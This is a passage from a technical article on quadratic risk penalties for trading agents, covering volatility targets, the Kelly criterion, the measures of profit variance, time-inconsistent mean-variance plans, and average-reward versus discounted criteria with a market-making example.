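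Another method sets γ from the agent's wealth. Relative risk aversion is γ multiplied by wealth and has no units, so a designer can choose a value for it and divide by the agent's wealth to get γ. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen use a γ of 10⁻⁹ per dollar, which they describe as a relative risk aversion of one for an investor with $1 billion.

That choice allows a lot of risk. Without trading costs, their strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83. If the investor holds the positions that are optimal without those costs, the standard deviation of annual profit is the Sharpe ratio divided by γ, or $830 million, which is 83% of the investor's capital. A relative risk aversion of ten would reduce this to 8.3%, close to the 8% that Boyd and colleagues give as an example of a manager's target. Jensen and colleagues tried relative risk aversions from 1 to 100. The method also requires the designer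 to decide whose wealth to use, which is unclear when a trading desk uses a small part of a bank's capital.

Designers often find it easier to say how much profit should vary. Rearranging the formula for the standard deviation gives

γ = Sharpe ratio/target standard deviation.

With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05 and a target of $1 million a day, γ is 5×10⁻⁸ per dollar. For a fund with $100 million, this amounts to a relative risk aversion of 5.

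A volatility target also partly protects against overconfident forecasts. If the designer believes signals are twice as strong as they are, the estimated Sharpe ratio doubles, and so does γ. The two errors cancel in p/(γσ²), so positions stay the right size. If the designer had set γ from wealth, it would not have changed with the forecast, and positions would have doubled.

The formula assumes free trading and no limits on positions. Edén Wallberg and Karolin (2026), in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns*, study private investors who cannot borrow or sell short. They point out that nobody can know in advance which γ will produce a given volatility, and that this γ changes with the set of assets and the scale of the forecasts, so they impose the volatility target directly. A designer who wants to keep the penalty can simulate the agent with several values of γ and pick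 one that gives acceptable risk.

Simulation is especially useful for a market maker, because γ affects how profitably it trades as well as how much risk it takes. A market maker with a low γ can wait for customers to take its inventory, whereas one with a high γ hurries to get rid of it. *Optimal High Frequency Trading in a Pro-Rata Microstructure with Predictive Information* (2012) reports that the ratio of average profit to its standard deviation rose from 0.007 to 0.20 as γ fell by a factor of 11, and recommends using the smallest γ that keeps risk sustainable.

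### Risk aversion as the price of a limit

Many firms give their traders a risk limit instead of a penalty. Suppose the standard deviation of profit may not exceed L. A trader that cares only about expected profit will hold the most that the limit allows, L/σ shares. The penalty leads to the same position if p/(γσ²) = L/σ, which gives

γ = (p/σ)/L.

This is the same formula as for a volatility target, but it uses the Sharpe ratio of the current signal. Half of γ is the Lagrange multiplier of the variance limit, which is the extra expected profit per unit of extra variance allowed. In the running example, a volatility limit of $50 corresponds to a γ of 0.001. Raising the permitted variance from 2,500 to 2,600 would therefore raise expected profit by about 5 cents.

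*Linear and Nonlinear Partial Integro-Differential Equations arising from Finance* (2022) treats the multiplier on a variance constraint as a measure of the investor's risk aversion. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) matches each required level of expected return to one penalty on variance, but finds that no such match exists for spectral risk measures, a family that includes expected shortfall.

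The correspondence also holds only for one decision at a time. If the signal doubles, an agent with a constant γ doubles its position to 10 shares, while the limit still allows only 5. Over many decisions, a constant γ corresponds to a limit on average variance, so the agent can take more risk when signals are strong if it takes less when they are weak. A designer can find this γ by raising it when average variance is above the limit and lowering it when average variance is below.

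Boyd and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to set the weight of a different penalty, which applies only to volatility above a target. They repeatedly solve the problem on past data with a hard limit on volatility, record the limit's multiplier each time, and set the weight to a high value among those recorded, such as the 80th percentile.

However, a γ inferred from financial institutions' behavior in calm periods can be too low for a crisis. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models institutions that are indifferent to risk but must keep their value at risk (a loss that they should exceed only rarely) below their capital. These institutions behave as if their relative risk aversion were equal to the multiplier on the limit. As losses use up their capital, the limit tightens and their apparent risk aversion rises.

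### What happens when volatility changes

If σ changes, a designer can keep either γ or φ constant, but not both. The table continues the example with a signal of $0.50 and compares an agent that keeps γ at 0.001 with one that keeps φ at 0.05. Both hold 5 shares when σ is $10. The value of each position is its expected profit minus the variance penalty, calculated with γ at 0.001 for both agents.

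| Noise σ | Shares, constant γ | Standard deviation of profit | Value | Shares, constant φ | Standard deviation of profit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20 | $100 | $5.00 | 5 | $25 | $2.19 |
| $10 | 5 | $50 | $1.25 | 5 | $50 | $1.25 |
| $20 | 1.25 | $25 | $0.31 | 5 | $100 | −$2.50 |

When volatility doubles, the agent with a constant φ keeps its 5 shares and takes twice as much risk. Its owner would now prefer it to hold no shares rather than 5. When volatility halves, the agent misses more than half of the available value.

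Since γ = 2φ/σ², keeping φ constant while volatility doubles cuts the implied risk aversion to a quarter. Feys calls this a structural misspecification. He suggests that a market-making desk calculate the γ implied by its φ and compare it with the γ implied by its quotes. If the two differ by more than estimation error, the desk is managing its quotes and its inventory inconsistently.

Volatility can change considerably. Edén Wallberg and Karolin report that a portfolio of 60% US stocks and 40% bonds had an average volatility of 8% over two decades, but about 23% during the 2008 financial crisis. Its variance during the crisis was therefore about eight times its usual level, so an agent with a constant φ would have had about an eighth of its normal risk aversion.

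A constant γ does not keep risk constant either. In the table, the agent with a constant γ halves its risk when volatility doubles, because the signal is now smaller relative to volatility. If the signal had doubled too, the agent would have held 2.5 shares and kept the standard deviation at $50.

Chan, Sircar and Zimbidis (*Optimal Trading under Instantaneous and Persistent Price Impact*, 2025) extend the model of Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen to changing volatility by holding the risk-aversion coefficient γ constant and multiplying it by the current variance. They find that when volatility returns quickly to its average, traders should reduce their positions while volatility is above average.

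Danielsson and colleagues describe how, if many institutions sell when measured risk rises, their sales push prices down and raise volatility further, which forces more sales. This feedback is a reason to be careful with noisy short-term estimates of σ², but it doesn't make a constant φ safe for an individual agent.

### Compounding wealth and the Kelly formula

An investor who reinvests all profits needs a different kind of average, because gains and losses multiply. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves the investor with 99% of the original wealth, although the average return is zero.

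Let f be the fraction of wealth that the investor puts into an asset, which is above one if the investor borrows. Let R be the asset's return in excess of interest, with mean μ and variance σ² (σ is now a fraction of the price instead of dollars per share). Each period multiplies wealth, measured relative to cash earning interest, by 1 + fR. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the growth rate over many periods is the average of log(1 + fR). *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to show that this average converges to E[log(1 + fR)]. For small z, log(1 + z) is about z − z²/2, so

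growth rate ≈ μf − ½(σ² + μ²)f² ≈ μf − ½σ²f².

The last step drops μ² because it is much smaller than σ² over short periods. The growth rate is highest at f = μ/σ², the Kelly criterion. For a bet with two outcomes, one of which loses the whole stake, *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the exact fraction as μ/(μ + σ²/(1 + μ)). This approaches μ/σ² as the expected return shrinks.

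To compare this with the penalty, multiply the growth rate by wealth W and write X = fW for the dollars invested. The result is

μX − (1/(2W))σ²X²,

which is expected profit minus the quadratic penalty, with γ = 1/W, as for logarithmic utility. The Kelly investor therefore has a relative risk aversion of one.

Suppose a share in the earlier example costs $1,000 and the agent has $1,000. Then μ is 0.05%, σ is 1%, and γ = 1/W is 0.001, as before. The agent borrows $4,000 to hold 5 shares. Its wealth grows by 0.125% a period, half its expected return of 0.25%. With 10 shares, its expected profit would double, but its wealth would not grow in the long run. With more than 10, its wealth would shrink even though every bet had a positive expected profit.

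The approximation leaves out the chance of ruin. If the agent holds 5 shares and owes $4,000, a 20% fall in the price wipes out its wealth. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) points out that if losses of this size have any positive probability, the expected logarithm is minus infinity.

Many investors therefore bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) describes this as accepting lower growth to make it less variable. Under the quadratic formula, betting half the Kelly amount keeps 75% of the growth with half the volatility and corresponds to a relative risk aversion of two.

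A Kelly investor must keep resetting γ to 1/W as wealth W changes. A constant γ suits an agent whose capital stays roughly the same, such as a trading desk that passes its profits to its firm and relies on the firm to cover its losses. The desk's profits add up without compounding, so the average profit per period can converge over a long run. If the desk successfully reinvested all its profits, its dollar profit would grow with its wealth and the average would have no finite limit.

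A constant γ becomes dangerous if losses reduce the agent's capital and nobody replaces it. In the example, an agent whose wealth has fallen to $500 would still hold 5 shares, worth ten times its wealth, so its long-run growth rate would be zero. Any further loss would make the growth rate negative unless the designer raised γ.

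## Which risks the penalty counts and which it omits

An agent with the quadratic penalty gives up expected profit to reduce uncertainty about its next profit, given the signal it already has. It ignores other risks, including long periods of poor opportunities, opportunities that worsen just as it loses money, and rare disasters hidden by a modest variance. A market maker with the penalty also ignores uncertainty about whether customers will trade, as Guéant's two models showed.

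### Four quantities called variance

"Variance of profit" can mean at least four things. To compare them, suppose γ is 0.001 per dollar and the noise has a standard deviation σ of $10. The trader's signal p is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of $1, and its persistence s is 0.9. Trading is free, so the trader holds p/(γσ²), or 10 shares for each dollar of signal.

The penalty includes only the conditional variance, which is the variance of the next profit once the trader knows its signal. When the trader holds 10p shares, this variance equals 10,000p², which averages 10,000 because p² averages one.

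The unconditional variance measures all variation in profit between periods, including changes in expected profit. By the law of total variance, it equals the average conditional variance, which the penalty counts, plus the variance of expected profit. The trader's expected profit is 10p², and p² has a variance of 2, so the second part is 200, or 2% of the first. In general, this fraction is twice the squared ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's, so it is small when signals are weak.

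The long-run variance is the variance of total profit over T periods, divided by T, as T grows. If the noise is independent over time and unrelated to the signal, it still contributes 10,000 per period. Expected profits contribute more than before, because a strong signal tends to last and good periods come in runs. The covariance between p² now and p² k periods later is 2s^(2k). Adding up these covariances multiplies the 200 by

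1 + 2(s² + s⁴ + s⁶ + …) = (1 + s²)/(1 − s²) ≈ 9.5.

Variation in expected profit therefore adds about 1,905, or 19%. If the persistence were 0.99, it would add 199%, and the penalty would count only a third of the long-run variance.

Finally, if an agent has a closing date, the variance of its final wealth under the trader's policy is roughly the long-run variance times the number of periods. But an agent that tries to reduce this variance directly will let its positions depend on its past profits.

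| Quantity | Value for the trader | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average conditional variance, one period | 10,000 | $100 |
| Unconditional variance, one period | 10,200 | $101 |
| Long-run variance per period | 11,905 | $109 |
| Variance of final wealth, 100 periods | 1.18 million | $1,087 |

The 19% that the penalty omits is a fairly benign risk. At the cost-free target, expected profit is never negative, so this variation is between periods of high and low expected profit. It matters mainly to an owner who needs a steady income.

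### When losses bring better opportunities

The calculation assumed that price noise is unrelated to changes in the signal, but the two are often correlated. If buyers overreact to bad news, for example, a fall in the price may raise the expected future return. A trader that owns the asset then loses money just as its opportunities improve, which makes its total profit steadier.

Let ρ be the correlation between the noise and the unpredictable change in the signal. Each price shock then comes with a change in expected profit that lasts for many periods. As a fraction of the variance that the penalty counts, this adds

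4sρ/(σ√(1 − s²)) ≈ 0.83ρ

to the long-run variance. With a correlation of −0.3, the long-run variance falls from 119% of the counted variance to 94%. With a correlation of +0.3, it rises to 144%. The penalty is the same in all three cases, and so are the positions of an agent that maximizes the penalized objective.

*Optimal Dynamic Asset Allocation with Transaction Costs* (Collin-Dufresne, Daniel and Sağlam, 2024) gives conditions under which the quadratic penalty leads to the same positions as exponential utility. In its model, prices and signals move continuously, trading costs are quadratic, and the agent has a closing date. The objective has two risk-aversion coefficients, one for price shocks and the other for shocks that affect only the signals. If the coefficients are equal, the objective is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. If the agent knows the path of the signals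 in advance, the objective reduces to expected profit minus the quadratic penalty, so an agent that maximizes penalized profit holds the same positions as one with exponential utility.

When signals are random, the two objectives generally differ. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues prove that the penalized agent takes the same positions as an agent that is not averse to signal shocks and assumes these shocks are uncorrelated with prices. The penalized agent acts as if it knew all future expected returns.

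If trading is free and the correlation is zero, an agent with exponential utility also holds p/(γσ²), however randomly the signal moves. If trading is free but the correlation is not zero, the agent adjusts this position to hedge against changes in its opportunities. For the trader in the example, far from its closing date, the formula in Collin-Dufresne and colleagues gives a position about 7% larger than the penalized agent's if the correlation is −0.3, and about 6% smaller if it is +0.3. With trading costs, even uncorrelated signal shocks affect the position.

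An agent with exponential utility may also hold an asset with no expected profit. Suppose the agent trades one asset on a signal, and the price of a second asset tends to rise when that signal weakens. Owning the second asset then compensates the agent when its opportunities shrink, much like insurance. An agent with the quadratic penalty never buys the second asset, because it adds variance without adding expected profit.

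Collin-Dufresne and colleagues measured the cost of ignoring these effects on the 25 largest US stocks, using prices from 2014 to 2019. Their signal was the number of purchases by private investors each day minus the number of sales, divided by the sum of the two. More buying predicted higher returns the next day for 21 of the 25 stocks, though the effect was often not statistically significant. Private investors tended to buy when prices fell, so the correlation between price and signal shocks was negative for every stock, from −0.13 to −0.42. The researchers estimated trading costs from an investment bank's records of large orders.

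They then tested both policies on the historical prices, over periods of three or six months. Taking the correlation into account raised the certainty equivalent by as much as 7.1%, from $2.40 million to $2.57 million, in a test with two stocks. With all 25 stocks, the gain was between 2.0% and 2.5%. The 7.1% gain partly reflects the choice of stocks, because one of the two was AT&T, which had the most negative correlation in the sample. Across all 2,300 possible sets of three stocks, the average gain was 1.9%.

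Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also gave both policies parameters estimated from the whole six years, which a real trader could not have known. They expect the gains to persist in a test without this advantage, but they did not run one. Their signal lost half its strength in 1.2 days on average, and the correlation should matter more for signals that last longer.

### A closing date that arrives at random

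The same work interprets discounting in the objective as a risk of closing down. An agent that discounts future rewards makes the same choices as one that does not discount but has a constant probability of having to close down in each period. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing each period, and so to an average life of 1,000 periods.

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues show that the penalized agent is indifferent to uncertainty about the closing date, whereas an agent with exponential utility dislikes it. The agent in the earlier example, with a γ of 0.001, a constant signal of $0.50 and 5 shares, values each period at $1.25 after the penalty. If it knows that it will trade for exactly 1,000 periods, the run is worth $1,250 under both objectives. If the closing date is random with an average of 1,000 periods, the run is still worth $1,250 under the penalized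 objective, but only about $811 under exponential utility. The discount factor can represent a random closing date, but a discounted penalty omits the risk that this randomness creates.

### Why an agent abandons its plan

A designer might prefer to penalize the variance of final wealth, since that is what the owner ends up with. But the agent's preferences can then change partway through, as in Feys's coin-toss example.

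This two-step example is adapted from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011). An agent first receives either nothing or $100, with equal probability. It can then accept or decline a certain $100. The agent values final wealth at its mean minus γ/2 times its variance, with γ at 0.05 per dollar. If it plans always to accept, its final wealth has a mean of $150 and a variance of 2,500, so the plan is worth $87.50. If it plans to accept only after first receiving nothing, it always ends with $100, so the plan is worth $100. The agent therefore prefers the second plan, even though that plan declines a certain $100 half the time.

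If the first $100 arrives, the plan requires the agent to decline a sure $100, even though accepting would now be better by its own objective. At the start, the difference between its two possible futures added to the variance, so the agent was willing to give up money to remove that difference. Once it knows which future it is in, it no longer has a reason to do so. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that such an agent may deliberately seek losses after an unexpectedly good start.

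Economists call such plans time-inconsistent. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Dynamic Targets for Expected Terminal Wealth* (He and Jiang) describes three ways an agent can respond. A committed agent follows its original plan even when it would rather not. An equilibrium agent treats its future selves as other players and makes the best choice it can now, given what it predicts they will do. A naive agent makes a new plan every period and carries out the first step, never anticipating that it will change its mind.

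The three behave differently even in a very simple market. Take a trader with a constant signal of $0.50, noise of $10, a γ of 0.001 and 100 periods to trade. The committed plan is equivalent to choosing a target for final wealth and minimizing the average squared distance from it. Here the target, K, is $1,284 above the trader's starting wealth. At wealth W, the trader holds

x = p(K − W)/(σ² + p²).

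It starts with 6.4 shares, then sells as it approaches the target and buys as it falls behind. The equilibrium trader holds p/(γσ²), or 5 shares, throughout. The value in the table is the mean of final profit minus γ/2 times its variance, calculated before trading starts.

| Agent | Shares at the start | Halfway, $642 ahead | Halfway, $642 behind | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 6.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $142 |
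| Equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 5 | $125 |
| Naive | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 | $122 |

The agent with the quadratic penalty also holds 5 shares throughout, so it behaves exactly like the equilibrium agent in this market. He and Jiang find a related result for equilibrium agents that must meet a target for expected final wealth. When expected returns and volatility are known in advance, these agents minimize the variance of the immediate change in wealth, subject to a condition on its mean.

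A program can commit to a plan more easily than a person can, because its designer can fix the policy in advance. The committed policy scores highest on the original objective, but its owner must be willing to let it hold nearly twice the equilibrium agent's position after a large loss. An owner who intervenes then will not get the $142.

### Penalizing variation along the way

Forsyth, Kennedy and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Trade Execution*, propose treating the variation of wealth during trading as a risk in its own right. They measure it by expected quadratic variation, the expected sum of squared changes in the portfolio's value over very short intervals. The squared change over each interval averages σ²x² times the interval's length, so penalizing quadratic variation with a coefficient of γ/2 is the continuous-time form of the quadratic position penalty.

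This penalty is additive over time, so it avoids time inconsistency. Under some assumptions about how prices move, quadratic variation also equals the variance of final wealth when the schedule of positions does not react to prices. The two measures differ once the agent responds to prices, because early gains and losses can then offset later ones.

In 2001, Almgren and Chriss derived a well-known method for selling a large block of shares. It gives the best fixed schedule for an investor concerned with the variance of the proceeds, but a schedule that responds to prices can do better by that measure. Forsyth and colleagues prove that if the investor penalizes quadratic variation instead, and the size of price moves does not depend on the price, the fixed schedule is optimal even among schedules that respond to prices.

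The choice of risk measure can change which strategy appears riskier. In *Comparison between the Mean Variance optimal and the Mean Quadratic Variation optimal*, Tse, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) simulated the sale of a block of shares with each objective. In one case with very high volatility, they set each seller's risk aversion so that both raised an average of $99.29 for every $100 of stock. The standard deviation of proceeds was $0.68 for the committed mean-variance seller and $0.82 for the seller that penalized quadratic variation. Measured by the square root of quadratic variation, the committed seller was riskier, at $0.93 against $0.84.

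Each seller beats the other by 10 to 20% on its own measure. The margin nearly disappears when both sell more slowly. When both averaged proceeds of $99.78, their standard deviations were $1.46 and $1.48, and their quadratic variation was the same to the nearest cent. The committed seller reacted much more strongly to price changes and sold faster after a rise. Tse and colleagues favor the committed strategy if the seller can accept a schedule that varies this much, because it performed reasonably well by both measures.

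van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2019), in *Mean-Quadratic Variation Portfolio Optimization*, compare the penalty with the equilibrium approach for investors who divide their money between a US stock index and Treasury bills. If investors can trade continuously and without constraints, the two approaches give the same strategy. The researchers then added yearly trading, limits on borrowing and, in some tests, trading costs. Over 20 years, the investor who penalized quadratic variation obtained almost the same combinations of average final wealth and variance as the equilibrium investor, and sometimes slightly better ones. That investor also reduced stock holdings more as the end approached. A committed investor still did better than both by the original mean-variance objective, but constraints on borrowing and insolvency made the advantage much smaller.

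These results support using the penalty for an agent that cannot or should not commit to a plan. However, they do not test the correlation that Collin-Dufresne and colleagues studied, because the model of van Staden and colleagues holds the stock index's expected growth rate constant.

### How hard variance is to optimize

The penalty also has a computational advantage. A Markov decision process models a sequence of choices in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Dynamic programming finds the policy that maximizes expected total reward in a time that grows moderately with the number of states, actions and periods. The same method works with the quadratic penalty because the penalty is part of each period's reward.

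Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the variance of total reward is much harder to handle. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. This means that an algorithm that always decided this efficiently could also be used to solve a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

The proof builds a decision process from a list of whole numbers. With probability one half, the process ends immediately with a reward of zero. Otherwise, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to add or subtract each number. The total reward has zero variance only if it is also zero in this second case, so the agent must split the list into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 5 and 8, it can add 8 and subtract the others. Finding such a split is a standard NP-hard problem when the list is long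 and the numbers are very large.

The problem is harder if the agent sees only the time and the current state, not the rewards it has already collected. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is then hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. If the agent can also use its accumulated reward and randomize its choices, their algorithm can approximate the best trade-offs between mean and variance. Its running time grows with the size of the largest reward, not just with the number of digits needed to write it down.

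Some of these problems are easy to solve even though the worst case is hard, as the formula for the committed trader shows. Xia and Yu (2025) give a more general method in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. They guess the mean of total reward, then penalize the squared distance from that guess instead of the variance. Dynamic programming can solve this easier problem if the state includes the reward collected so far. They then replace the guess with the mean that the resulting policy produces, and repeat.

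Xia and Yu prove that this procedure reaches a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. They also give a condition under which it finds the best solution overall, which a standard portfolio problem meets. In their experiments, the method also found the best policy for managing a queue, but it found only local optima for managing a warehouse's stock.

In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) measure risk by the unconditional variance of one period's reward, which is easier to optimize than the variance of the total. They maximize the Sharpe ratio, which is the average reward divided by the square root of this variance. Dynamic programming cannot handle a ratio directly, so they instead maximize the squared average reward minus a multiple of the variance. The multiple is the square of the best Sharpe ratio found so far, and they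 update it after each round. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the ratios keep rising until they reach the highest possible value, for both average and discounted rewards.

This objective would include the 2% in the trader example but not the 19%, because the unconditional variance does not depend on the order of rewards. A run of 50 gains followed by 50 losses has the same variance as alternating gains and losses. The objective would also change the trader's positions. When trading is free, the Sharpe ratio is highest if positions are proportional to p/(σ² + p²) instead of p/σ², because unusually profitable periods also add to the variance. With $10 noise, this makes the position about 1% smaller for a typical $1 signal and half as large for a $10 signal.

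### Equal variance, different tails

All four variances have a further limitation: they depend only on the average size of squared deviations. Consider two gambles:

- The first gains $110 or loses $90, with equal probability.
- The second gains $20.05 with a probability of 99% and loses $985 with a probability of 1%.

Both gambles have a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $100. When γ is 0.001, the mean minus the penalty is $5 for each, so a penalized agent is indifferent between them. An agent with exponential utility and the same γ values the first at $5.01 and the second at $2.88. When γ is 0.01, the penalized agent values both at −$40, while the agent with exponential utility values the first at −$33 and the second at −$525.

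Raising γ makes the penalized agent take smaller positions in both gambles but doesn't make the agent prefer the first. To distinguish them, the designer needs an objective that depends on the tails, such as exponential utility or expected shortfall. Some learning agents use such objectives.

The second gamble is also dangerous because its variance is hard to estimate. There is a 37% chance that the large loss never occurs in 100 periods. An agent that estimated variance from those periods would then see 100 identical gains and calculate a variance of zero. Its cost-free target, p/(γσ²), would be infinite, and only a hard cap would limit its position when the loss came.

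## Long-run average and discounted profit

An agent's reward in each period is its profit minus (γ/2)σ²x². The designer has to combine these rewards into one number. If trading has no end date, adding them up doesn't work, because a policy that earns $1 a period and one that earns $2 both have an infinite total. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace two solutions. Howard studied the average reward per period in 1960, and in 1962 Blackwell turned to a discounted sum that Bellman had used earlier.

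### Two definitions

Write R(t) for the reward in period t. For an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy, the long-run average is

g(s) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T−1)],

and the discounted value is

v(s) = E[R(0) + β·R(1) + β²·R(2) + …].

Suppose an agent pays $100 to connect to an exchange and then earns $1 a period. Its rewards are −100, 1, 1, 1, and so on. Its average over T periods is 1 − 101/T, which is 0.899 after 1,000 periods and 0.9999 after a million. The limit is 1, the same as for an agent that never had to pay. A fee of $1 million would not change the limit, because any finite loss divided by T approaches zero as T grows.

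The discounted value is −100 + β/(1−β). With β = 0.99 this is −$1, so the agent would rather never connect. Raising β by less than 1%, to 0.999, makes the value $899, so the agent would rather connect.

### The average-reward equation

To find the policy with the best average, the agent needs to know how its current action affects later rewards. The average-reward equation expresses this with two unknowns, the gain g and the relative value h:

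g + h(s) = max over actions of { reward + E[h(next state)] }.

The gain g is the best achievable average reward per period. The relative value h is the extra total reward from starting in one state rather than another. In the equation, each period's reward plus the expected change in h equals g when the agent acts optimally.

In the exchange example, the agent is either connected or not. Set h to zero when it is connected. The equation for that state is then g + 0 = 1 + 0, so g is $1. When it isn't connected, it can pay the fee or wait:

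1 + h = max{−100 + 0, 0 + h}.

Waiting cannot attain the maximum, since 1 + h would then equal h. The agent therefore pays, and h is −$101, made up of the $100 fee and the $1 that the agent doesn't earn while connecting. Waiting for one period would give 0 + h, or −$101, compared with −$100 for paying at once. The equation thus accounts for the dollar lost by connecting a period later, even though a single delay doesn't affect the average.

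*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the relative value of a policy as the expected sum, over all future periods, of each period's reward minus the average reward. Here the sum is (−100 − 1) + 0 + 0 + …, again −$101. Only differences in h between states matter to the agent, because adding the same amount to h in every state leaves the equation true.

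To see why g is the best average, apply the equation to each period and add up the results. Under any policy, expected total reward over T periods is at most

gT + h(first state) − E[h(state at time T)],

and it equals this amount if the agent always takes a maximizing action. If h is bounded, dividing by T removes both h terms in the limit, leaving g.

The equation uses a single g for all states, so the best average must be the same from every starting state. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, this holds if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Researchers call such a problem communicating. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, explain that the agent can then undo any mistake. The result also holds for weakly communicating problems, which can have extra states that the agent eventually leaves for good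 whatever it does. The trader qualifies if its positions and signals take finitely many values, since it can trade back to any permitted position and its signal visits all its levels. With unlimited positions, the argument also requires the expected h at time T to grow more slowly than T. The quadratic penalty helps by discouraging very large positions.

A stricter condition is that every fixed policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting. In these problems, called unichain, every policy's average, even a bad policy's, is the same from every starting state. The best average can be the same from every starting state even when neither condition holds. In the exchange example, the agent could stay unconnected forever, and once connected it never goes back, yet the best average is $1 from both states.

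If some decisions are irreversible, g can differ between states. For example, a trader may have a positive gain while it is still trading, but its gain is zero once its firm has permanently closed the account. Yu and Heidt give the two equations for this case. The agent first finds the actions that maximize the expected g of the next state, then uses the equation above to choose among them.

### What happens as discounting vanishes

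To compare the criteria, split each reward into the average g and a deviation from it. The discounted sum of the constant part is g/(1−β). As β approaches one, the discounted sum of the deviations approaches h. For β close to one, therefore,

v(s) ≈ g/(1−β) + h(s).

Multiplying the discounted value v by 1−β gives g + (1−β)h(s), and the second term goes to zero as β approaches one. The formula is exact in the exchange example, where −100 + β/(1−β) equals 1/(1−β) − 101. With β = 0.999, (1−β)v is 0.899, the same as the plain average over the first 1,000 periods.

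Writing (1−β)v as a weighted average of rewards also explains the limit. The reward t periods ahead has weight (1−β)β^t, and these weights add up to one. As β rises, the weights spread over more periods, so any fixed number of early rewards has less total weight.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses the approximation to define h, the relative value under the best policies, as the limit of v − g/(1−β) as β approaches 1. This limit always exists in finite problems, and it selects one of the many functions h that solve the average-reward equation.

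The convergence of values does not establish that an agent can use the same policy under both criteria. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes discounted value for every β above some threshold below one. Blackwell proved that finite problems always have such a policy, which also maximizes the long-run average. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the discount factors from zero to one split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The exchange example has two intervals. The agent should stay out when β is below 100/101 (about 0.9901) and connect when β is above it.

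Blackwell optimality also rules out waste that doesn't affect the long-run average. An agent that waits a million periods before connecting still averages $1, but its policy is not Blackwell optimal. Among policies with the best average, a Blackwell-optimal one has the best relative value. Policies can still tie on both measures. Receiving a single dollar now or next period gives a gain of zero and a relative value of $1 either way, but the earlier dollar is worth more at any β below one. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes a sequence of further tests that break such ties, and Blackwell-optimal policies pass all of them.

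The threshold for β can be close to one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten correct answers, and warns that a β too far below one can favor short but less accurate policies. For example, if one policy solves 90% of problems in 100 steps and another solves 80% in 50 steps, an agent prefers the more accurate policy only when β exceeds about 0.9976.

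### A market maker with three inventories

In *Logarithmic Regret in the Ergodic Avellaneda–Stoikov Market Making Model*, Cao, Šiška and colleagues (2025) solve the average-reward equation exactly for a market maker with a quadratic inventory penalty. They prefer an infinite horizon to a fixed closing date because selling the whole inventory at a set time would be costly, so a real market maker would not do it.

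In Cao and colleagues' model, buyers and sellers each arrive at random at an average rate λ. A customer accepts a quote at distance d from the market price with probability exp(−κd), where κ is customers' sensitivity to price. Each trade is for one unit and earns the market maker d. As in Guéant's models, the price has no predictable part. Holding an inventory of q incurs a penalty of φq² per unit of time. Cao and colleagues treat φ as a number the market maker chooses, so volatility doesn't affect its quotes unless the designer ties φ to variance.

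Their method works for any inventory limits, but three permitted inventories, −1, 0 and 1, are enough to show how it works. At +1 the market maker stops bidding, and at −1 it stops offering to sell. In continuous time, only changes in h appear in the average-reward equation:

g = −φq² + max over d of λ·exp(−κd)·[d + h(q−1) − h(q)] + max over d of λ·exp(−κd)·[d + h(q+1) − h(q)].

The first maximum is for a sale, which reduces inventory by one, and the second is for a purchase. When inventory is at a limit, the term for the trade that would break that limit drops out.

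Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the best quotes:

- ask distance = 1/κ + h(q) − h(q−1)
- bid distance = 1/κ + h(q) − h(q+1)

The 1/κ term is the same fixed markup as in Guéant's Model B. The rest compensates the market maker for how a sale changes its situation. The market maker asks for more when the sale would leave it worse off and accepts less when the sale would relieve it of unwanted inventory.

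Putting these quotes back into the equation leaves exponentials of h. The substitution w(q) = exp(κh(q)) makes the equation linear:

κg·w(q) = −κφq²·w(q) + (λ/e)·[w(q−1) + w(q+1)],

where e is about 2.718 and w is zero outside the limits. This means that multiplying the list of three w values by the matrix with rows (−κφ, λ/e, 0), (λ/e, 0, λ/e) and (0, λ/e, −κφ) only rescales the list, by a factor of κg. Such a factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Exponentials are positive, and for this kind of matrix only the largest eigenvalue has a list of positive values. The average reward is therefore the largest eigenvalue divided by κ.

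By symmetry, w(1) = w(−1), which leaves two equations:

- κg·w(1) = −κφ·w(1) + (λ/e)·w(0)
- κg·w(0) = 2(λ/e)·w(1)

Now let κ be 1 per dollar and let one buyer and one seller arrive per minute on average. Eliminating w gives g(g + φ) = 2/e², so

g = ½·[−φ + √(φ² + 8/e²)].

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per minute, g | $0.520 | $0.473 |
| Relative value of one unit of inventory, h(1) − h(0) | −$0.347 | −$0.443 |
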